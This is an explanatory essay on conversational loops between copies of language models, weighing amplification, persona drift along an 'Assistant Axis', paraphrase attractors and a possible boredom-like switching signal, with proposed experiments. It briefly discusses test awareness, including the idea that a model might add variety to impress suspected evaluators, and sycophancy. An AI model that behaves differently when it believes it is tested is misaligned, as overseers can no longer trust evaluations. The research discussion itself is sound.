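Two speakers can reinforce each other's tone without repeating any words. Alexander, writing at Astral Codex Ten, compares self-play with an experiment in which people asked ChatGPT to reproduce a photograph, then to reproduce the copy, and so on. Each version differed slightly from the last, and after hundreds of rounds the people pictured had become grotesque racial caricatures. Alexander suggests that the model had a bias towards depicting diversity that was too small to notice in one picture but accumulated over the rounds.

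Alexander thinks Claude's spiritual bias comes from its character. Anthropic presumably trained it to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the most natural character with those traits is, in his words, "kind of a hippie". Such a character will stay on topic if a user asks about flatworm genetics, but in self-play without a task, the bias can build up. He calls this "just a theory".

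However, models don't exaggerate every tendency they share with their partner. Ko and Geiping had models debate a topic and answer a questionnaire about it after each turn, scored on a five-point scale. When two copies of the same model had no side to defend, their scores settled at a level that depended on the model. Grok stayed more supportive and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint, but neither became steadily more extreme. Amplification alone therefore doesn't explain why warmth grows when opinions don't.

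Near-silence is another difficulty, since amplification would seem likely to produce longer and more ecstatic messages. Perhaps the copies amplify brevity as well as warmth. If each copy answers a short message with a slightly shorter one, the messages will shrink to almost nothing.

### A character that follows its partner

Post-training could give models both the initial bias and a habit of going along with it. Ko and Geiping note that researchers generally attribute models' tendency to agree with and flatter the other speaker to training on human ratings. A person who rates a single pleasant reply has no reason to consider how the fiftieth would sound. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also cite evidence that training on human preferences narrows the range of a model's outputs. In self-play, both speakers have these tendencies, so neither is likely to object or say something unexpected.

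A model can agree with its partner even about which of them is the user. In *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each insisted on being Claude and took the other for the user. In one run, a copy gave in after two exchanges, apologised, and spent the rest of the conversation as a grateful human asking for productivity tips. Copies of Sonnet 4.5 never gave in but still ended up exchanging goodbyes, so a loop can form without such submission. It can also form without post-training, since Maiti and colleagues recorded conversations between base models and most of these ended in repetition too. Post-training may matter more for which loop appears, as it did across the OLMo checkpoints.

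In a 2025 essay, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested why a model might lose its usual character. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, developers never fully defined the assistant they wanted post-training to produce, so a model fills in the character with patterns from its training. Ko and Geiping connect this with the idea that, without a human partner, the character moves towards whatever training reinforced most. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which copies of Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from their original persona within eight rounds of talking to each other.

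Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this kind of drift inside three open models. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, including consultants and ghosts, and recorded its average internal activity in each role. They subtracted the average over all roles from the activity of the ordinary assistant to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how closely the model resembles its default assistant. When they pushed Llama and Gemma far enough away from the assistant, both began to write mystical, poetic prose.

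In another experiment, more advanced models played users and held conversations of up to 15 turns with the three models. The three models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Copies of Claude that discuss their own consciousness are having a similar conversation, so they might drift for the same reason.

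A model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just said. From the latest user message alone, Lu and colleagues could predict between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. It seems the models did not keep drifting on their own, and an ordinary request should bring a drifting model back. In self-play, though, the next message comes from a copy that has also drifted. Each copy could keep the other away from the assistant end of the axis, even if neither would stay away with a different partner.

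This partly conflicts with Alexander's account, which treats the spiritual state as an exaggeration of Claude's usual character. The axis suggests that the state is a departure from the assistant. Lu and colleagues also found that pushing base models towards the assistant end made them mention spiritual or religious purposes less often, which favours the idea of a departure. But they didn't study Claude, and their conversations had a simulated user with a topic to discuss. Researchers could compare the two accounts by tracking two copies' positions on the axis as an open conversation turns spiritual. If the copies stayed near the assistant end, that would favour Alexander's account.

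### Convergence without a conversation

Feedback can produce a loop even when a model is only rewriting text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The model saw only the latest version each time. Most sentences can be paraphrased in many ways, but the models soon alternated between two groups of similar versions, so each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier.

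Wang and colleagues measured this by calculating how much editing it would take to turn each version into the one from two rounds before, on a scale from zero to one. They subtracted the average from one, so a perfect two-step cycle scores one. For English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and GPT-4o scored 0.81. The cycle persisted when they switched at random between four prompts and when they alternated between four models. It also appeared in other tasks, such as polishing a paragraph (0.86) and translating it back and forth (0.87).

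The procedure contributed to the cycle. In each round, the researchers generated ten paraphrases and passed on the most probable one, which favours familiar wording. When they picked one of the ten at random instead, the cycle weakened. Replacing 5 percent of the text with synonyms after each round reduced the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around reduced it to 0.62.

Wang and colleagues link the cycles to a model's ability to reverse these tasks. If one sentence paraphrases another, the second also paraphrases the first, so the model can easily go back. Courtesies are similar, since a goodbye is a natural answer to a goodbye. An explanation of how volcanoes erupt, by contrast, doesn't naturally lead back to the question that prompted it. This difference may help explain why so many conversations get stuck in thanks and farewells, although the study didn't include conversations.

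In another test, the model saw the last two versions, not just the latest, and had to write something different from both. It cycled through three versions instead of two. Similarly, a switching signal that only steered models away from their most recent messages might leave two models rotating among a few old subjects without ever finding a new one.

Paraphrasing doesn't allow a change of subject, so these cycles are not evidence about boredom. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave models more freedom. A model received a text written by a person and had to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with the result, and so on for 50 steps. They ran five chains for each combination of six models, three tasks and 20 starting texts, or 1,800 in total, and scored every text for toxicity, positivity,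 reading difficulty and length.

To look for attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicted a text's final score from its initial one:

final score = c + k × initial score

If k lies between −1 and 1, running the chain repeatedly brings the score towards c / (1 − k). With c = 0.3 and k = 0.4, for example, that limit is 0.5, and a text that starts at 0.9 would reach 0.66 after one chain and about 0.56 after two. Perez and colleagues treat an attractor as stronger the closer k is to zero. They found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Continuing a text produced stronger attractors than taking inspiration from it, and rephrasing produced the weakest. This fits the idea that a conversation without a task is especially likely to get stuck.

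Their measure, however, shows only how little a chain's final score depends on its starting score. If the final scores were random, the fitted line would be flat and the method would report an attractor of maximum strength. The toxicity scores did gather in a narrow peak near zero, which is real convergence. But the positivity scores from the two Llama 3 models gathered around two separate values, so a single attractor describes them poorly.

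The chains also support Alexander's point that a single reply may not show where a series of replies will lead. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral's first outputs were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but by the ninth step Llama's were much less toxic. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them. Feedback can therefore shrink messages as well as expand them, which makes near-silence easier to reconcile with amplification.

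The post-trained models had stronger attractors for toxicity and weaker ones for reading difficulty than base versions of the same models. If warmth behaves like toxicity, post-training could make a conversation more likely to settle into warmth.

### A switching signal that loses

A simple calculation shows how two models could have a switching signal and still get stuck. Let x(t) be the intensity of the conversation's tone at turn t, starting from zero, and suppose that it changes as follows:

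x(t+1) = (a − s) × x(t) + b

Here a is how strongly the speakers amplify each other, s is how strongly a switching signal pulls the conversation back towards an ordinary tone, and b is a small constant bias. In this example, a is 1.05 and b is 0.02, and the conversation counts as stuck once x passes 0.5.

| Pull of the signal (s) | Intensity at turn 30 | Long-run intensity | First turn above 0.5 |
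|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | keeps growing | 17 |
| 0.03 | 0.81 | keeps growing | 21 |
| 0.06 | 0.52 | 2 | 29 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.4 | never |

With s = 0.03, each turn multiplies the intensity by 1.02 and adds the bias, so the tone keeps growing. With s = 0.10, each turn removes 5 percent of the intensity before adding the bias, and the tone stops rising at 0.4, where that loss equals the bias of 0.02. With s = 0.06, the tone also stops rising, but only at an intensity of 2, well inside the loop.

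The signal of 0.03 delays the loop by four turns. Someone who had only the transcripts wouldn't see this delay, because they couldn't compare the models with otherwise identical ones that lacked the signal.

The numbers are invented, and no real tone can grow forever. A more serious problem is that s stays the same, whereas a switching signal should grow as the exchange goes stale. If s instead starts at zero and rises by 0.002 each turn, the conversation gets stuck at turn 20. Its intensity peaks at about 0.77 near turn 39 and drops back below 0.5 at turn 62. An experiment that ended after 30 turns would record the loop but not the recovery.

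Feedback of constant strength therefore can't hold off a steadily growing signal forever. For the loop to last, either the signal must have an upper limit or the feedback must grow too, as it does when repetition makes a model more confident. Otherwise, the models should change the subject in a long enough conversation.

### Whether an ineffective signal counts as boredom

A defender of the missing-signal view could reply that a signal too weak to change behaviour hardly serves the function that defines boredom. Bench and Lench, for example, explain boredom by the change of goal it brings about. If hundreds of conversations all end in a loop, a signal that delays the loop by four turns is of little use to the models. Positing a hidden signal also risks circularity, because one can always suppose that something stronger cancelled it.

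Elpidorou's definition is more lenient, since it requires only an attempt to restore satisfactory engagement. To apply it to a loop, researchers would need evidence of that attempt, such as an internal state that pushes towards a new subject but fails to produce one.

A stronger answer is that a signal can serve its function in one setting and fail in another. Suppose the same model talks to a person who returns less of its warmth, so that a falls to 0.98. Without a signal, the tone would settle at 1 and the conversation would get stuck, but with s = 0.03 the tone would settle at 0.4. So the same signal that only delayed the loop in self-play would prevent it in an ordinary conversation, which is the function boredom should serve according to functional theories. This answer also avoids the circularity, because it predicts that the signal will become visible once the partner stops amplifying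 the tone.

### Cutting the feedback

The most direct test would replace one speaker with a script. The scripted messages should be polite and brief, without returning the model's warmth. They should also avoid questions such as "What else interests you?", which would themselves prompt a change of subject. The experimenter would record how often the model changes the subject at each stage of the conversation. The results would suggest that a live partner had been masking a signal to switch only if the model changed the subject more often as the exchange went stale.

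Claude Mythos Preview wrote stories for the user who kept sending "hi", which suggests that a partner who adds nothing can leave a model free to try something new. But the model may have invented the stories because it had so little to respond to, rather than because the exchange had become stale.

An experimenter could help separate the effect of warmth from that of mutual amplification by taking one speaker's messages from an earlier loop and sending them to a new copy in their original order, whatever the copy replied. The messages would be as warm as before, but the copy's replies could not influence them. If the copy stayed in the loop, one-sided warmth would be enough to keep it there. This outcome is plausible given the dependence on the latest message that Lu and colleagues found.

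The effect of shortening the visible history is harder to interpret. A model that sees only the last two messages can't become more confident from 40 turns of repeated text, but like the models that Maiti and colleagues used, it can't detect the repetition either. The test would therefore remove both the feedback and the input that a switching signal needs.

A better version would hide the repetitive messages and add a short note giving the number of turns the speakers had spent on the subject. The experimenter could vary this number independently of the true count. If a larger number made a change of subject more likely, the model would be responding to information about staleness, which the repeated text may have overridden. Other runs should include an irrelevant control note, such as the number of words exchanged. Even then, the model might treat a large number as a hint to change the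 subject.

Researchers could also change the subject in a conversation that is already stuck. They might replace one farewell with a question about volcanoes and count the turns until the speakers resume their goodbyes. Conversations that open with the same question would show how long the subject normally lasts. If the speakers went back to their goodbyes much sooner in the stuck conversation, the earlier messages would probably be the cause, and deleting them should remove the difference.

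A return to the loop wouldn't prove that the models lack a switching signal, since the feedback could build up again. In the calculation with s = 0.03, resetting the tone to zero gives the speakers another 21 turns before they get stuck. In Zhang's informal experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent more than twenty exchanges debating whether a hot dog is a sandwich and still ended in farewells. They may have been drifting back towards a loop, or they may have finished the debate and had no way to end the conversation.

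With open models, researchers could also interfere with the feedback inside a speaker. Lu and colleagues developed a method called activation capping, which limits how far a model can move away from its assistant character. Let h be the model's internal activity at one layer, v a direction of length one along the Assistant Axis, and τ the lowest position the researchers allow. The method replaces h with:

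h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

The term h·v is the model's current position on the axis. If that position is 2 and the lowest allowed position is 5, the method adds 3 units in the direction of the assistant. If the position is above 5, the method changes nothing. Lu and colleagues capped several layers at once and reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on prompts that assign a dangerous persona, without lowering scores on their ability tests.

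In self-play, capping one speaker would stop it from following its partner away from the assistant persona. If the conversation then stayed out of the spiritual state, drift would probably be necessary for that kind of loop. The experimenter would still have to check the conversation's subject as well as its tone, because two models that remain in the assistant persona might spend the rest of the conversation offering to help each other.

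## When a model notices the repetition and changes subject

Kaj Sotala describes the best-documented exception to these loops in *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. He connected two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, told each that it was talking with another AI and could discuss whatever it found interesting, and sent a single dot as the first message. Both copies had extended reasoning switched on, so each wrote a private reasoning trace before it replied.

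For seven messages, the copies discussed what it is like to be a language model. In the eighth, one wrote that there was "something almost too comfortable" about their commentary on their own commentary, and proposed writing a story together. The other agreed that the discussion had been "hitting a wall". Over the next six messages, they wrote about Marigold and Lens, two damaged minds that exchange messages on a forum outside time while a third voice slowly absorbs them.

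The copy that proposed the story wrote that it would still be "obviously about us", and a story about two AIs losing their memories is close to the earlier subject. The activity changed more clearly, from analysis to fiction. Functional theories concern changes of activity, so this still counts as a switch, though a weaker one than a move to an unrelated subject such as volcanoes.

### The reruns

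Sotala went back to the same seven messages several times and generated new continuations, some with other models taking one or both sides.

| Speakers from message 8 | When the activity changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Two Sonnet 4.5 copies, reasoning on (original) | Message 8 | A story, then thanks and dots |
| The same, first rerun | Messages 8 to 9 | A dialogue in which every line has two meanings |
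| The same, second rerun | Messages 8 to 9 | A story written under strict rules |
| Two Sonnet 4.5 copies, reasoning off | Message 12 | A description of an impossible stairwell |
| The same, first rerun | Never | Claims of shared consciousness, then thanks and "Complete" |
| The same, second rerun | Messages 11 to 12 | A description of a library of unfinished books |
| Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 | Message 8 | Word games, ending in single palindromes |
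| GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 | Message 11, proposed by Sonnet 4.5 | An imaginary archive of half-formed wishes |
| Two GPT-4o copies | No clear change | Messages that end with nearly the same sentence |

Sotala concludes that extended reasoning seems to amplify the tendency to change activity, but the evidence is thin. Excluding the original run, which prompted the test, both runs with reasoning had changed activity by message 9, and none of the three without it had. If reasoning made no difference, both early changes would fall in the reasoning runs one time in ten. The evidence that reasoning affects whether the copies change activity at all is even weaker, since four of the five reruns eventually did.

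All these runs also share earlier messages that made it easier to change the subject. The second message listed storytelling among the things the copies could do, so they had an alternative from the start. In the fifth, one copy asked the other to point out any pattern it was repeating, and in the sixth the other did so. The copy that criticised the conversation in message 8 was partly continuing this activity.

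The runs with other models don't settle how much this history mattered. When Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote the eighth message, it too announced that it was going to break the pattern. Sotala took this as a sign that the cause lay in the conversation so far rather than in Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-4o continued the discussion from the same point, and Sonnet 4.5 later complained that they were going in circles. Perhaps the first seven messages prompted only some models to change course. Two copies of Kimi moved into poetry, which Sotala thinks they might have done anyway.

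Only two of the runs with Sonnet 4.5 started from the beginning. In one, two copies built a chain of words, tried a fill-in-the-blanks game, and then spent many messages on whether they knew what they were about to write. They eventually discussed whether to try another experiment, decided to stop, and thanked each other. Sotala finds this run hard to interpret. In the other, Sonnet 4.5 talked to Kimi, which proposed that they speak in several labelled voices. The conversation turned into poetry about mirrors, dots and a hum of 8.3 hertz, and stayed that way through a long series of goodbyes. Sonnet 4.5 thus broke one pattern but went along with another when its partner kept adding to it, as the feedback explanation would predict.

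### The loop came back

The story in the original run ended at message 14. In message 15, one copy thanked the other and asked whether to rest there or go somewhere else. The other replied, "I'm not reaching for another question or another frame." More thanks followed, and the last three of the 22 messages were single dots. Changing activity had delayed the familiar ending by a few messages.

If a switching signal prompted the change at message 8, something must explain why it did not prompt another at message 18. The copies may have been responding to a particular kind of staleness. Circular analysis is a recognisable fault in writing, and a model may have learned to correct it. An exchange of thanks has no comparable fault, since each message is a proper reply to the one before. The copies may also have treated the conversation as finished. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5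 longer conversations with itself, it reached the spiritual phases and stayed there, so whatever prompted the change in Sotala's run evidently doesn't prevent loops in general.

Introducing the third voice was a smaller correction, made within the story. The copy that introduced it explained that the two characters would otherwise have been "spinning in their mutual uncertainty forever", and its partner agreed that this had saved the story from a death spiral. Elpidorou's theory allows for an agent to respond this way, by making an activity more engaging instead of leaving it.

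### Whether the traces reveal a signal

The reasoning traces seem to show what causes a change of subject, but in one of them the copy may simply have been agreeing with its partner. Before message 9 of the second rerun with reasoning, this copy wrote that it could feel a "sense of diminishing returns approaching", which is close to what a switching signal should track. However, its partner had just written, in message 8, that their discussion would soon stop yielding new information, and the copy wrote "I can feel it too" in the same trace.

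The partner's own trace is better evidence because nobody had yet complained about the conversation. It reads, "I want to avoid just continuing the same meta-loop." In the first rerun, however, the traces before the change contain no mention of staleness. In them, the model describes the other copy's last message as delightful, and one trace includes a reminder to bring something new. Sotala did not save the traces from the original run.

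In a later post, *How I stopped being sure* (2025), Sotala argues that such remarks should be given some credence. The conversation had been getting stale, and the copy that wrote that it wanted something with constraints and imaginative freedom then proposed something with both. He infers that an internal state something like satisfaction with the conversation had built up over time, and that a change in this state led the model to act. This comes closer than any other published statement to claiming that a language model has a switching signal, although he doesn't use the term or discuss theories of boredom.

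Sotala cites an Anthropic experiment with Claude Opus 4.1 as evidence that a model's reports can draw on its internal states. The researchers asked the model what word a sentence about a crooked painting brought to mind, then edited the transcript so that it appeared to have answered "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model normally called it an accident. When the researchers had also inserted the concept of bread into its internal activity at the right point, it sometimes claimed the word as its own choice, so it was checking something beyond the visible text. But it then invented a poor reason why a painting should suggest bread, and Sotala notes that Claude models also give a false account of how they add two numbers.

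The experiment concerned a different model and a single word, so it supports the claim about conversations only indirectly. The trace also has a simpler explanation. The whole conversation is in the model's input, so the model could have judged on the spot that it was repetitive, as it could with a transcript of two strangers. That judgement would still be a switching signal if it grew firmer as the conversation went stale and made a change of subject more likely, even if no mood had been building since the first message.

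### Where the behaviour might come from

Sotala was surprised because a preference for variety is of little use to most chatbot users. Someone working through mathematics problems doesn't want the model to suggest a story about mathematics instead. So he looked for training that might have produced the preference as a side effect.

One possible explanation for the change is training against sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. Two copies that keep affirming each other might look sycophantic, and a model trained to avoid this might change the tone. It would then be responding to excessive agreement, whether or not the conversation was stale, and not to the switching signal that theories of boredom describe. Sotala doubts this explanation because flattery never comes up in the traces and the copies were just as agreeable when they wrote the story.

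Sotala is more intrigued by the possibility that the behaviour comes from training on long coding tasks. A coding agent that keeps trying the same failed repair needs to notice and try another, and earlier Claude models playing Pokémon had got stuck repeating strategies that didn't work. Training that corrected this could have carried over to conversation. Sotala reports that readers generally found this explanation the most plausible. One wrote that Sonnet 4.5 still gets caught in loops when coding, but less often than its predecessors. Nobody appears to have compared versions of the model with and without such training.

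Training on tasks such as coding could explain why a model changes subject. This explanation is compatible with a switching signal, because training could have produced one. A coding agent that estimates its progress and changes tactics when progress slows has a switching signal for coding. The model may use the same estimate in conversation, or it may have carried over only a surface habit, such as proposing a project after several messages of abstract discussion.

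Another commenter on Sotala's first post attributes the change to greater self-awareness, meaning the ability to detect a cycle in one's own behaviour and break out of it. The commenter distinguishes this from knowing about one's situation, since two similar models could know equally well that they are AIs in an experiment, yet only one might break the cycle. But a model can describe its loop accurately and carry on, as speakers in a meta-loop do, so this explanation still lacks the step from detection to change that a switching signal provides.

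A third commenter wonders whether a model trained to keep track of its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, moves on from repetitive output to save space. Staying in a loop would then have a downside, as the theory of Kurzban and colleagues requires. But a conversation of about twenty messages was probably too short to run out of space. And when Kellogg told models running alone how much of their token budget was left, many still repeated themselves.

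Another explanation in the comments combines boredom with test awareness. *Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model sometimes speculated that it was being tested in extreme or contrived scenarios. The commenter suggests that Sonnet 4.5 became good at modelling other minds in order to recognise tests, and now gets bored when it can predict where a conversation is going. Boredom here is a signal to switch, which is close to Schmidhuber's account. If so, Sonnet 4.5 should get bored with copies of itself sooner than with an unfamiliar model. There are too few runs to check this, and in the one with GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.5 had no chance to reply before message 9.

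Test awareness could also lead a model to change the subject without boredom. A model that suspects someone is assessing its conversation might add variety to make a good impression, regardless of what the exchange is yielding. The traces that Sotala published contain no mention of a test.

### A user who only says "hi"

In self-play, each copy's partner changes along with it. A user who sends only "hi" is a much simpler partner, because the next message will be the same whatever the model writes. Anthropic tried this on several Claude models in one-off tests. Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared irritated, warned that it would stop responding, and then answered only with "No response" in brackets. Claude Opus 3 wrote about the meditative rhythm of the greetings while inviting the user to move on at any time. Claude Opus 4 gave fun facts about successive numbers, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies.

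Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic tested this way at scale. For roughly seven turns, it remarked on the pattern and seemed confused. It then settled on a way to entertain itself, such as a newsletter or a serial story, and developed it over 50 to 100 turns, often building towards a climax at a round number. In one story, eleven animals from a land called Hi-topia set out to confront Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. Along the way, the model often urged the user to say "hi" again or tried to get them to say something else. Eventually, its replies shrank to one or two emoji or to "hi".

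Several of these responses resemble what functional theories predict. Sonnet 3.5 tried to leave, as far as a model can when it has to reply. Mythos Preview turned a dull exchange into a game, which Elpidorou counts as a way to relieve boredom. Its attempts to get the user to say another word fit Bench and Lench's suggestion that a bored person may prompt others to change the situation. Opus 3's response is closer to the ritual that, on some theories, need not be boring. Since Anthropic tested the earlier models only informally, these differences may be partly due to chance.

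Copies of Mythos Preview talking to each other usually ended in a loop, while the same model kept a story going for dozens of turns with this user. This somewhat supports the idea that a live partner masks a signal. But "hi" contains nothing specific to answer, so almost any reply fits, and a model trained to be helpful and avoid repeating itself may well produce a story.

The delay before the stories began is equally ambiguous. A boredom signal that grew with each empty greeting might take seven turns to become strong enough to trigger a switch, or the model might need seven turns to infer that the user was repeating the greeting on purpose. Varying the greeting ("hello", "good morning", "hey there") would help distinguish these explanations, because the exchange would be just as unrewarding but the pattern would be less obvious.

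In the final stage, Mythos Preview's replies shrank to emoji even though the user wasn't responding to anything it wrote. This counts against the feedback explanation, because it shows that a model can fall nearly silent without mutual amplification. The model may have gradually matched the length of the user's messages, or the story may have ended and left it with nothing to add. Either way, the change of activity didn't last, and it didn't last in Sotala's run either.

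### Whether a learned habit counts

If the coding explanation is right, training simply taught Sonnet 4.5 to recognise repetition and propose something else. One could object that this is a skill, like checking spelling, and has nothing to do with boredom. A person who habitually varies their conversation may do so without ever being bored.

A learned habit can count as a switching signal, because the definition does not specify where the internal state came from. People's capacity for boredom presumably comes from evolution and learning, and a functional theorist would still call it boredom. Sotala suggests that people may have come to prefer varied conversation in a similar way, as a by-product of learning to solve problems.

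The definition excludes habits that respond to the wrong thing. One model might propose a new activity in message 8 of every conversation, while another might do so whenever the speakers have discussed themselves for several messages in a row. Either could have made the proposal in message 8 of the original run. But the first would also interrupt a conversation that was going well, and the second would not change the subject if the speakers kept exchanging farewells. A switching signal should not interrupt productive exchanges, and it should respond to forms of staleness that the model's training did not single out.

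Theories of boredom differ on whether a signal that makes a model change subject when it detects repetition would count as boredom. It could count under Elpidorou's theory if the model was trying to restore satisfactory engagement. Bench and Lench would also require an emotional response that had faded, and Danckert and Elpidorou would require a desired level of engagement to compare with the actual one. A rule for spotting repetition includes neither, so it could make a model change subject, as boredom would, without the drive that these theories attribute to boredom.

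The evidence so far fits a narrow habit at least as well as a general signal to switch. Sonnet 4.5 changed activity when the conversation consisted of self-analysis but not when it consisted of thanks. Still, the runs refute the strongest form of the missing-signal view, which holds that nothing could ever lead these models to comment on a stale exchange and then leave it.

### A larger replication

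A better experiment would vary whether the model reasons before replying, which model it is, and how predictable its partner is. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 would be useful to include because Sotala saw only the later model break a pattern. Adding two more models that can also run with or without reasoning, and using three kinds of partner, would give 24 combinations, or 1,200 conversations at 50 per combination.

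The model's conversation partners should be scripts, so that they cannot respond to its tone. One could repeat a fixed sentence, a second could reword the same idea each time, and a third could add a new fact on the same subject. An open model's average prediction loss on each message could measure how predictable each partner is. If boredom with a predictable partner explains the change of subject, the model should change it soonest with the partner that repeats a fixed sentence and latest with the one that adds new facts. A model changing the subject to impress testers would have no obvious reason to follow that order.

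Three conversations of each kind are far too few to compare Sonnet 4.5 with and without reasoning. Suppose that it changes activity in 90 percent of conversations with reasoning and 60 percent without. With three of each, the standard error of the difference (its typical variation by chance) is about 33 percentage points, which is larger than the 30-point difference. With 50 of each, the standard error is about 8 points.

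The experiment also needs to separate length from staleness, since both increase as a conversation goes on. The experimenter could give a model a prepared history of 20 messages, in which either the last 4 or the last 16 are repetitive. If the model changed activity in 10 of 50 runs after the short repetitive stretch and in 30 of 50 after the long one, conversation length could not explain the difference. The repetitive stretch should consist of self-analysis in some histories and thanks or storytelling in others. A general signal would trigger a switch with all of them, while a habit learned from one kind of text might do so only with that kind.

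Unlike the messages in Sotala's run, the histories should not contain lists of other activities or requests to look for patterns. People who don't know which version they are reading should judge separately whether the subject changed and whether the activity changed. The conversations should continue well beyond the first change, because a working signal should trigger another switch when the new activity goes stale.

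## Repeated farewells and the option to leave

In a farewell loop, two models keep thanking each other or saying goodbye. Unlike models in the spiritual state, which mostly describe something they are sharing, these models say that they are finished. They appear to be trying to stop, but the script keeps prompting them for another message. A farewell loop is therefore weaker evidence that the models lack a switching signal than its length suggests.

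### Why a goodbye leads to another goodbye

*Opening Up Closings* (Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks, 1973) describes how people end conversations in paired steps. One speaker indicates that they have nothing to add, often with a word such as "well" or "okay". The other can then raise a new matter or pass in the same way. If both pass, they exchange goodbyes. The second goodbye shows that both accept the ending, and neither then owes the other a reply.

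In self-play, the second goodbye doesn't end the conversation, because the script delivers it as a new message that needs an answer. Each reply to a goodbye therefore prompts another reply. Another goodbye is both the polite response and the one a language model is likely to predict, since a question about volcanoes, for example, would be an unlikely reply and would seem to ignore the other speaker's wish to leave.

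Falling silent doesn't help either. In Zhang's *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from paragraphs to single words, then to thumbs-up emoji, and finally to a bracketed note saying there was no response. One copy pointed out that it had just responded to a non-response. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 sent invisible characters. According to Zhang, a model can't generate nothing, so it generates the closest thing it can.

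The Alignment Forum survey, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, includes a similar exchange between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They agreed that they had reached a natural end, told each other to take care and exchanged four blank messages. One then remarked that trading silences was only the final form of the loop, and both said "Until next time". The script still required a reply to each blank message, whether or not it was truly empty.

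In another of the survey's conversations, one copy of Claude played a human user and tried to leave in character. The user said a final goodbye, exchanged several hearts with the assistant and closed the laptop. For one model in the survey, goodbyes took up 30 to 50 percent of the turns. The same problem appears in consumer products. TechRadar's *ChatGPT saying goodbye to ChatGPT is the funniest thing I’ve seen* describes a video of two iPhones running ChatGPT, each of which answered every goodbye from the other.

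Developers of agent software prevent endless loops with limits on turns, time or spending. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) argues that a loop is a problem only when no effective limit covers it, since agents work by repeating a cycle of actions. Self-play scripts also have such a limit. So when two models spend the last 12 turns of a conversation saying goodbye, that count depends partly on where the experimenter set the limit.

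### Loops about being unable to stop

Most of Claude Mythos Preview's conversations with itself ended in a meta-loop about being unable to conclude. Anthropic reports that the model also tends to wind down conversations with people, or look for a final word, earlier than they expect, even when it seems engaged and the topic is pleasant. After one user pointed this out, the model broke off its reply mid-sentence. When the user asked whether something had cut it off, it answered that it had stopped on purpose.

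This habit could produce a meta-loop even if neither speaker feels trapped. If each speaker tries to send the last message, each attempt gives the other something to answer. A remark about the failure to stop is even easier to answer than a plain goodbye, because the other speaker can agree with it, explain it or propose a remedy. The exchange continues until it reaches the script's turn limit, so only the last message goes unanswered.

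If the speakers have a goal of ending the conversation, they resemble Elpidorou's frustrated agent more than a bored one. But frustration doesn't fully explain their behavior, because they could stop trying to end the conversation and talk about something else. Their messages show that the plan to stop keeps failing. An agent with an effective switching signal should eventually abandon such a plan, so a long meta-loop is stronger evidence against an effective signal than a plain exchange of goodbyes is. Copies of Opus 4.6 came closer to abandoning the plan. After concluding that a person was probably running the script, they addressed that person, offered to help if they received a normal message, and wrote comic scenes for their audience, but they still ended up exchanging farewells.

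People also have trouble ending conversations, though for a different reason. In *Do Conversations End When People Want Them To?* (2021), Adam Mastroianni and colleagues asked people about 932 conversations, some with a person close to them and others with a stranger. The conversations almost never ended when both speakers wanted. On average, the length a speaker wanted differed from the actual length by about half the length of the conversation. The researchers call this a coordination problem that people can't solve because they hide their wishes about when to leave.

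In a farewell loop, both models' messages openly express a wish to stop, but neither model has a way to leave. If, as the human results suggest, conversations between people who can leave rarely last as long as either person wants, then the length of a conversation between models that can't leave is very weak evidence of what either was getting from it.

### When Claude Opus 4 could leave

When Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 end their conversations at any time, the copies did so after about seven turns. The prompts were as open-ended as in the ordinary runs, and the copies again discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely. They typically ended the conversation naturally before it reached spiritual language, emoji exchanges or silence.

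The spiritual phase may therefore begin where a conversation would normally have ended. Speakers often thank each other before closing a conversation, and a pair that can't close it has to say something after the thanks. This fits Bowman's description of a natural stopping point followed by gratitude and then bliss. If this account is right, the two kinds of loop would differ in how the models fill the extra turns.

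The result is hard to interpret further because the system card gives only the approximate average. It doesn't report the number of runs, how the exit times varied or how Anthropic described the option to the models. If the copies had a one in seven chance of ending the conversation at each turn, regardless of its content, the average conversation would still last seven turns. About 54 percent of conversations would be over by turn 5, and 10 percent would continue past turn 15. A signal that grew as the conversation went stale should produce fewer very early and very late exits, so the full set of exit times would be more informative than the average.

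Anthropic also let Opus 4 leave conversations with 850 simulated users, played by another Claude model. Anthropic sorted the users into 18 categories and counted the conversations that Opus 4 ended before turn 7, a cut-off taken from the self-play average. Opus 4 most often left conversations involving harmful requests, privacy violations or sexual content. It rarely left conversations that involved coding, legal advice or explaining concepts.

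Aversion could explain why Opus 4 left the harmful conversations, but it doesn't explain the self-play exits well. Anthropic identified philosophical discussion of digital consciousness as one source of the model's apparent happiness in conversations with real users. The self-play copies were warmly discussing the same subject when they left. They had either got all they were going to get from the discussion or reached the point where such conversations usually end.

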